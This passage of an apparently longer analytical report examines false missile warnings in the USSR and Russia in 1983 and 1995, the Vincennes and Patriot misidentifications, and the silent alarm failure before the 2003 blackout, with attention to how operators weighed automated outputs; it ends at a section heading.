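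## False missile warnings in the Soviet Union and Russia, 1983 and 1995

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check NORAD's computers against working sensors. Soviet officers could not do this when a warning appeared on 26 September 1983, because the satellite itself had registered sunlight as missile exhaust. In January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket off the coast of Norway, but nobody had told them that scientists were launching one.

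### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

The first Soviet system of warning satellites was called Oko, an old word for "eye". Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres wide and an infrared sensor to detect the hot gas from a missile's engine. Smaller telescopes gave operators a wider view in infrared and visible light. The satellites sent their images directly to a control station called Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow.

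Sunlight is the main problem for such a sensor, because clouds reflect it at some of the same wavelengths that missile exhaust emits. American satellites looked down at the Earth and filtered out most of this reflected light on board. The Soviet designers tried to avoid it by placing their satellites where the American missile fields would appear at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space.

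*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains a second benefit of the shallow view. Sunlight reflected from the edge of the Earth crosses a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it. But the same air also hides a missile until it has climbed to 10–15 or 30–40 kilometres, depending on the wavelength. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in exchange for fewer false alarms.

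The satellites got this view from a long, narrow orbit that rose from about 600 kilometres to almost 40,000 and took nearly 12 hours. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, and once a day the top was high over northern Europe, where the satellite could see the American missile fields on the horizon. Each satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous cover required at least four. The full design had nine, partly to make it unlikely that reflected sunlight would blind every satellite on watch at once.

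Western analysts usually explained these orbits by the poor quality of Soviet sensors. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, accepts this as one reason but gives others. The military did not require Oko to detect missiles launched from submarines, so the system did not need to watch the oceans. A satellite hovering over the right part of the equator would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory. The early satellites also wore out in about two years, and these orbits were cheaper to reach.

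The system was still unreliable when the military put it into full service in 1982. Only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days, and the software had problems too. Forden and colleagues write that nine satellites were in orbit on the night of the alarm, but Podvig's later data on satellite lifetimes suggest that seven were working.

### How sunlight became five missiles

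Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was approaching the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had a large field of nuclear missiles, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the Sun.

Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one point. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor at a shallow angle, like mirrors. High clouds also sit above most of the air that would have absorbed the light. The viewing angle, which was meant to reduce the sunlight reaching the sensor, therefore greatly increased it on this occasion.

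Oko's computers registered one missile launch, then four more as other clouds began to reflect sunlight. The later warnings seemed to confirm the first, but all five had the same cause.

Forden and colleagues say it is a guess that clouds caused the signal. They calculated the positions of the satellite and the Sun but had no Soviet sensor data to show what caused it. In a 2002 history, Podvig attributes the false warning to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. The two explanations are compatible, since the software had to distinguish missiles from other bright spots.

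### What the duty officer saw

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, was responsible for checking satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command centre. He was also an engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department responsible for Oko's algorithms, spent most of his time adjusting its software, and worked regular shifts to stay familiar with it.

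In Petrov's later accounts, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch" in red. The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov told the Sun Journal that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post above the control room. He ordered them over the intercom to sit down and get on with their work, although his legs felt like cotton.

The reliability rating was weaker evidence than it sounds. A warning had to pass about 30 checks, and Petrov was suspicious that this one had passed them so quickly. If the checks all used data from the same satellite, which seems likely, they could show only that the signal resembled a missile, and a bright enough reflection could pass them all.

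Petrov had few other sources to consult. In a 2013 interview he recalled that a support team had found no missiles, but the rules required him to base his decision on the computer's output. A different command centre controlled the ground radars, which could provide independent evidence. He could telephone his superiors, but they had no better information about the satellites than he did and seem to have been calling him for an explanation.

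The radars could not detect missiles from Montana until they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes into their half-hour flight. Petrov had no fixed deadline, but the longer he took to decide, the less time the country's leaders would have to act. By his own account, he decided after about five minutes that the warning was false. Accounts differ on whether he reported this to his superiors or simply did not pass the warning on.

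### How good were his reasons?

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He had been trained to expect a huge American first strike, intended to destroy Soviet missiles before they could be launched. Five missiles would have left most of the Soviet missiles intact and invited retaliation.

Petrov's reasoning was a sound use of prior knowledge, and Bayes' rule shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that only one American attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, while a faulty sensor would typically show just a handful. Seeing only five would then make the odds of an attack about 50 times lower. Petrov could judge an attack less likely without knowing what had gone wrong with the satellite.

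Petrov also knew that Oko was new, and he distrusted it. This too should have made him believe the warning less, because a system that often malfunctions gives more false alarms. An officer who knew only that the screen showed "highest" reliability could reasonably have believed the warning more than Petrov did.

Petrov's third reason for doubting the warning, that the ground radars showed no missiles, was weaker than it sounds. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who interviewed Petrov for a 1999 article, pointed out that the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon. Five minutes after a real launch, they would still have shown nothing. The lack of detections became strong evidence only once the missiles should have come into view. Physics Today lists the radars among his reasons for doubt without making this distinction.

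Other prior knowledge pointed towards an attack. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Soviet intelligence officers abroad were looking for signs of a surprise attack. Someone who gave more weight to these tensions might have believed the warning. Petrov said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported a launch.

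Petrov was never certain that the alarm was false, but wrongly dismissing it would have done less harm than the popular story suggests. If the missiles were real, the radars would probably have detected them after about 15 minutes, and the leaders would have received a second warning through another command centre. They could have lost half of their warning time, which was serious, but confirming a false attack during a crisis could have been worse.

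### Did Petrov prevent a war?

NTI, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes on its web page *The Man Who Saved the World* how Petrov had a "gut feeling" and, despite protocol, reported the warning as a false alarm, which may have prevented all-out nuclear war. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, added that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, deeply distrusted the Americans.

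Podvig thinks Petrov did the right thing but doubts that he prevented a war. At least three levels of assessment and decision-making stood between Petrov's command and a launch order. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He thinks Westerners wrongly assume that it planned to launch its missiles on warning, as the United States could.

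Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York. It said that no one could consider using nuclear weapons based on a single system, and that radars, satellites and intelligence reports would all have had to confirm the attack. The mission had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, so its statement is weak evidence by itself.

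Podvig's case is stronger because it also rests on how the Soviet Union built its warning system. Oko watched only the land-based missile fields, and the radar network had gaps, so the system could not detect every kind of attack. A country that depended on launching before the first explosion would have had good reason to fix these weaknesses sooner. But a 1972 Soviet plan aimed to make launch on warning possible, and Oko was part of it, so doctrine alone cannot rule out Blair's scenario.

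For the 1983 false alarm to have led to war without Petrov, several senior officers would have had to accept that five missiles were an American first strike, and the leaders would have had to order a launch before the radars could show whether any missiles were coming. The computers may also have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically. If so, Petrov's superiors already knew about them, and he contributed an expert's opinion that they were false. That opinion was valuable because a confirmation from him would have made the warnings much harder to dismiss, but this is far from showing that there would have been a war without him.

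Petrov's superiors treated him inconsistently. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-warning forces and helped make the incident public in the 1990s, said he had noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov recalled that Votintsev promised him a reward, but that he then received a reprimand for not writing up the incident in the duty log. He thought investigators wanted to blame him because rewarding him would have drawn attention to the people who had put a faulty system into service.

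### What the Soviet Union changed

In 1984 the Soviet Union began stationing an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, where it stayed above the same point on the equator. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle similar to that of the other Oko satellites but from a different direction, so sunlight was unlikely to cause false detections on it and the others at the same time. Engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections.

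Forden and colleagues take the new satellite as a sign that their explanation of the alarm is right. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because plans for such satellites predated the alarm. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had registered positions for geostationary warning satellites in 1981 and originally planned to begin using some of them in 1982. The false alarm may have sped up the programme.

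The second viewing angle still did not provide dual phenomenology, or confirmation from two different kinds of signal, because both sets of satellites detected infrared light. The Sun could also blind the geostationary set. Radar could provide a different signal, but only once the missiles came over the horizon. The Soviet government had ordered satellites that could detect a missile against the Earth's surface in 1979, but the first did not reach orbit until 1991.

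### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya, off north-western Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian warning radars detected it. Scientists had launched many research rockets from Andøya, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than usual and flew much higher.

On Russian radar it looked remarkably like a Trident, the nuclear missile carried by American submarines. Forden and colleagues compared the two flights and found several coincidences:

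- The first two stages of the Black Brant fell away too low for the radars to see. The empty third stage coasted into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage.
- The fourth stage then climbed at a speed and height similar to those of a Trident during its second stage.
- The rocket also threw off its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident.

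They consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern. The radars had measured a real rocket accurately enough to show that it was moving away from Russia, so the mistake was in how the measurements were interpreted.

The Black Brant crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to blind the Russian radars before the main attack. So even a single missile flying away from Russia could have been part of an attack, though it might seem less threatening than the five that Petrov had dismissed. His argument that a real attack would involve more missiles fails if the first missile is meant to prepare the way for the others.

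In 1995, the Oko satellites, which had caused the 1983 alarm, provided the best evidence against an attack. All nine satellites in elongated orbits were working, with a geostationary one in support, and they detected no launches from the American missile fields. A blinding strike made little sense if no land-based missiles followed it. But the satellites could not provide the same evidence about submarine launches. This may be why the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

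### How dangerous was it?

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. According to some Western accounts, Russian submarine commanders also received orders to prepare for retaliation. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. Estimates of how close Russia came to launching therefore depend heavily on assumptions about what happened inside the command posts.

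An article in Scientific American (1997) calls the incident frightening and treats it as evidence that keeping nuclear missiles ready to fire at short notice is dangerous. In a Cato Institute paper, Forden counts it among four false alerts for nuclear war in about 20 years. The Russian military, however, insisted that the command system had worked exactly as intended, because officers had identified the rocket as harmless and stopped the alarm in time.

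The Russian claim is probably right about the outcome. Relations with the United States were far better than in 1983, the satellites detected no land-based missiles, and one missile could not have destroyed Russia's forces. But the claim omits how little time there was. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars detected it. The Russians took about ten minutes to resolve the alarm, which could have used up all the warning time in such an attack.

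Experts also disagree about how the decline of Russia's warning system affected this risk. By 1999, the satellites left the American missile fields unwatched for almost five hours a day. In their 2000 article, Forden, Podvig and Postol warned that a similar rocket would now be more dangerous, because Russia's leaders would have less information to reassure them. Two years later, Podvig wrote that there was virtually no chance of an irreversible decision based on such an error, because officers knew how poor the system had become and would not trust it enough to launch.

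Each argument is plausible, but Podvig's later one depends on the leaders knowing about the faults as well as the engineers did and remembering them under pressure. The argument from distrust is also less reassuring now that Russia has modernised its warning system, as Ryabikhin describes in a 2019 report for the Nautilus Institute.

### Advance notice of launches

Norway had notified about 30 countries, including Russia, weeks before the launch. The Russian foreign ministry received the notice but did not pass it to the General Staff, so it never reached the radar crews. An unnamed Russian general later told the press that the notice had asked for seafarers to be warned, and that officials had followed this request literally, warning sailors but not the military.

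Advance notice gives a radar crew an ordinary explanation for what the sensors are about to detect. If the crew knows the launch site, the time window and the expected path, it can compare them with the track on the screen. For a rocket like the Black Brant, the crew would also benefit from knowing that the stages might resemble a Trident's. A general announcement of a research launch would not tell them this.

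The notice has to reach the person at the screen, and someone has to update it if the launch is delayed. It cannot prove that a launch is harmless, since an attacker could announce a research rocket and fire a missile instead. The crew should therefore use the notice to predict the rocket's track, and become more suspicious if the rocket departs from it.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, but their agreement did not cover the research rocket launched from Norway in 1995. After that incident, officials revised their notification procedures. In 2002, countries that joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on missiles, committed to announcing ballistic missile and space launches in advance.

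The US Congressional Budget Office studied ways to improve Russia's access to missile warning data so that Russia would be less likely to launch missiles because of an error. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange information on launches, but it never opened.

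## Aircraft mistaken for attackers by USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

The officers who faced false missile alarms between 1979 and 1995 had several minutes to check them, and nobody fired. In 1988 and 2003, American crews had about a minute to make the final decision, and they shot down aircraft that were no threat. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries, the US Army's ground-based missile defence units, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

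The computers on Vincennes correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. In Iraq, the Patriot software misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews believed it.

### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a radar to computers, display screens and missile launchers. Aegis could track many aircraft at once and measure each one's position, speed and altitude. It could not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even tell a large one from a small one, so the crew had to work out what an aircraft was from other evidence.

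The crew of Vincennes were already in a gun battle when they detected the aircraft. Iranian gunboats had fired at the ship's helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 Iranian time Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. Commanders had warned of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft.

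Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, four minutes after the shooting began. The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty combined the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

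| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military transponder code and an F-14; began warnings on the civilian distress frequency |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
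| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire; warnings continued |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported falling altitude from about 15 miles |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | First missile left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. The airliner's pilots answered none of the warnings. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with take-off and climb to listen to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Flight 655 stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but flew 3 or 4 miles from the centre line, which Rogers considered unusual for an airliner.

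### How the airliner became an F-14

A transponder is a radio device that answers a query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, for its whole flight. But at 10:20 the operator responsible for identifying aircraft announced a Mode II code, 1100, that US forces associated with Iranian F-14s.

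He had read the Mode II reply from a separate indicator, which displayed replies from a window set at a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner at take-off, the window lay over Bandar Abbas. He had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The weather that day allowed radio signals to travel unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, although he could not establish which one. The main computer, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

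The mistake soon spread to the ship's other displays when an operator tagged the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. People looking at the tag could not tell that it was based on a momentary reading that the main computer did not support. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody else disputed the F-14 report. The identification operator had checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but the timetable was less useful because the flight was delayed.

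### A climb recorded, a descent reported

The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and read a number from a small display on his own console. That display did not show the rate of climb, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one.

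Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, gave updates on it whenever the internal voice line was free. He reported that it was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or that he might have swapped the two numbers. An approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, so a series of ranges read aloud would sound like a descent.

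The crew's memories are poor evidence of what their displays had shown. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missile had hit it, as it fell into the sea. The tapes contradicted the ship's own report after the engagement, which described an aircraft descending at 7,800 feet and flying at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes a similar account that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the public. He said that the plane had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, all of which the tapes also contradicted.

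A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also detected it and was sharing its track over the ships' data link as 4131. The Aegis computer correctly matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away.

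The tapes show that an operator on Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds. He had been following the airliner under that number at take-off. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 and 450 that crew members later gave for the airliner, which never went much above 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old number and got the wrong aircraft. The similar speeds suggest this, but no recorded conversation confirms that the operator passed these figures to anyone.

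### Human error or poor design

The Navy blamed human error under stress. Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's information. Two Navy medical specialists advised Fogarty on why the crew's account differed from the tapes. They described "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced of a story, in this case an F-14 attack, unconsciously distort new evidence to fit it.

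The battle with the gunboats gave the crew good reason to be stressed. At 10:20 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from desks in the command centre. Rogers considered the boats the most immediate danger and kept his display on them, so he depended on spoken reports about the aircraft. His main adviser on air defence, who was also talking to headquarters by radio, passed on the report of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. So many people were using the internal voice line that its quality dropped and the crew had to switch between two channels.

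Critics blame the equipment's design for many of the same events. During a battle, the crew had to move the transponder window by hand, look up altitude away from the main screens and work out from memory whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The firing controls also caused trouble. The tapes show an inexperienced officer repeatedly pressing the wrong buttons in response to the prompt "select weapon", while a colleague requested the same authorisation more than 20 times.

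Crowe defended Aegis and the crew, but after visiting a mock-up of the command centre, he recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, which gave critics some of their best evidence. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and vital data to stand out so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays.

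The captain of USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and several of his crew thought it was an airliner. He had noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and had detected no fighter radar. Sides was not in a gun battle, which supports the Navy's account. But the comparison only partly tests the two explanations, because the aircraft was not flying towards Sides and so his judgement was easier.

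Stress made mistakes more likely, and the equipment made these ones easy to make and hard to notice. A trend arrow on the large screens would have shown Rogers that the report of a descent was wrong, even if the petty officer had been under the same strain. The arrow might not have saved the airliner, though. Crowe thought that no single error had been critical, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the remaining nine miles. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

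Both men thought Rogers's decision was reasonable given what he had heard. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer drew criticism for not verifying the information he gave the captain. Even so, the Defense Secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memorandum the US Department of Defense published with the investigation.

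### A Tornado with the flight path of a missile

Patriot's main job in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters such as Patriot's own. Software compared each object's flight with stored criteria and displayed a symbol for the object's apparent type.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. They fired a Patriot missile, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, explains that the system's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation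 missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the software analysed. Even if the radar measured all of these correctly, the software could still misclassify an aircraft. Russian radars had similarly tracked a research rocket accurately in 1995, but it looked like a Trident missile.

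The crew had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to a US Central Command report cited by the aviation news site FlightGlobal. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the software's classification and the destruction of the aircraft. The figures may measure different things, since a crew does not necessarily start to decide as soon as a symbol appears.

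They had few ways to check the label in that time:

- **The transponder.** The crew sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches.
- **A second code.** All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor. If the power supply had failed, however, the Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1 either.
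- **Other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed dangerous, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on how to recognise a false alarm.

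The Patriot crew had almost no evidence against the computer's classification, so "automation bias" is a poor description of their error. The lack of a reply to the identification signal seemed to confirm that the target was a missile. This was weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either, and the software had already used the lack of a reply in its classification.

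### The F/A-18 and the wider pattern

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 near Karbala. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. A second battery's identification would only weakly confirm the first's, because similar radars and software can make the same mistake.

US investigators blamed the operators, finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary left out which procedures they had violated and why both batteries had misidentified the aircraft. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

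A month later, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Defense Secretary, gave much more weight to faults in the system. It found three main shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The links between Patriot and other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face in Iraq.

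The board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had wrongly labelled one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and fewer than one label in five would have been correct. Because missiles were so rare compared with aircraft, an instruction to trust the software would have been very dangerous over Iraq in 2003, although it would be sensible during a mass missile attack.

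Crews also saw false missiles that they did not fire at. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accidents involving automated systems, quotes a CBS journalist who spent time with Patriot units. He described screens that showed incoming missiles when there were none, and others that showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

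Patriot succeeded at its main task. All nine of those engagements were successful or probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Crews that acted more slowly or hesitantly might have done worse, so simply making every crew wait could not be the remedy.

### Who decided to fire

Captain Rogers of Vincennes decided to fire without a recommendation from the ship's Aegis system, and he turned the firing key himself. He had first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, which was evidence against attacking it.

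In the Tornado case, a crew also launched the missile, but most of the reasoning behind the launch came from the software. A minister told the British Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft (Hansard, 2004). In another press report in the AI Incident Database, a British defence official described a strict computerised procedure. Once the symbol had appeared and the transponder query had gone unanswered, the rules allowed the crew to fire, and their training encouraged them to do it quickly. They could have refused, so the software's influence was still indirect. Their position was much like that of the Strategic Air Command duty officer who ordered an alert in 1980 because of a number on a screen.

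It is less clear how far the missile launch against the F/A-18 was a human decision. Soldiers were found to have broken launch procedures, so people contributed to it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* states that an operator fired two missiles. But that entry also wrongly describes Patriot as a Navy system, so its details are not reliable. Patriot can operate in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone intervenes, and the Defense Science Board called its operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". If a battery fires in that mode, the computer has a direct effect, and the operator is a monitor rather than a controller, in Leveson's terms.

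The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. The air defence adviser on Vincennes could have discovered the mistake by looking at his console, but a Patriot operator who looked more carefully at the screen would have seen the same wrong symbol. Telling crews to trust the computer might have helped in 1988 but contributed to the deaths in 2003. An independent source could have helped in both cases. Vincennes had one, because the crew of Sides doubted that the aircraft was an F-14, but their doubts never reached Rogers.

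### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder window follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train with simulated airliners near hostile targets. Crist promised to correct the local rule that labelled every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. The Defense Secretary approved the investigation and sent it to the Navy for action, so the Navy had instructions to examine the displays, but this does not establish that it changed them. In the 1990s, the Navy ran a research programme on tactical decision-making under stress, which included work on better displays.

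In Britain, the senior officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an identification check with a controlling authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every type of failure in the Tornado's identification equipment. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that it was carrying out the recommendations, but it gave no dates or results.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, connect air defence systems better and give Patriot operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It was puzzled that Mode 4's known problems had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. SpaceNews reported in 2005 that the Pentagon still had to do more to limit the risk.

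The board also expected Patriot to gradually become a new system called MEADS by about 2015, with three radars per battery and much better connections to other units, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS. Operational testing was also limited. In one round, the Pentagon had only one flight simulator for Patriot and could test only one battery at a time, although the 2003 accidents had involved crowded skies and poor links between units.

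Misidentification has continued on Navy ships as well. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire. A crew can misidentify an aircraft for many reasons, so the accident alone does not show that the Navy had neglected the lessons of 1988.

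## The silent alarm failure before the 2003 North American blackout

Unlike the people in the military cases, who responded to a threat that did not exist, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, missed a real one on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Their alarm software had stopped without any sign, and for almost an hour and a half they believed that their grid was healthy while its main lines were failing. Soon after 4 p.m. a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days, and the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up the next day, reconstructs what happened in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

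### What operators learn from silence

A power grid has far more switches, voltages and power flows than a person can watch. Sensors in power plants and substations send readings to an energy management system, the set of computers and displays that operators use to run the grid. Its alarm software sounds a status alarm when equipment changes state, for example when a switch opens and disconnects a line, and a limit alarm when a measurement, such as the power on a line, leaves its safe range.

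Without alarms, operators would have to page repeatedly through many separate displays without knowing which one mattered, so they sensibly wait for the alarms. While the software works, an hour without an alarm is good evidence that no line has failed, but operators also see no alarms when the software is broken.

NORAD's constant test messages had at least shown that its communication lines were working. FirstEnergy had no similar check on its alarms, although designers can build an alarm system that signals its own failure.

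### The afternoon of 14 August

Times are local, and all the lines named are 345-kilovolt lines, the large ones that carried power towards Cleveland and Akron.

| Time | FirstEnergy's computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | | A generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, shut down |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the alarm software then stalled | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line disconnected and reconnected |
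| 14:41 | The server running the alarms failed, and a backup took over | |
| 14:54 | The backup failed | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line failed |
| 15:08 | Staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line failed |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton line failed for good |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that nothing was updating | |
| 16:06 | | Sammis–Star line failed, and the cascade began |

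All three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had touched overgrown trees. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag closer to any trees below. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so even working software would not have raised a limit alarm before the line failed. The first useful warning would have been the status alarm at 15:05.

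Most of the energy management system kept working. It collected accurate readings and passed them to neighbouring companies, so FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed lines on their own displays. They had no reason to look, so their inaction was an omission error.

### The race condition

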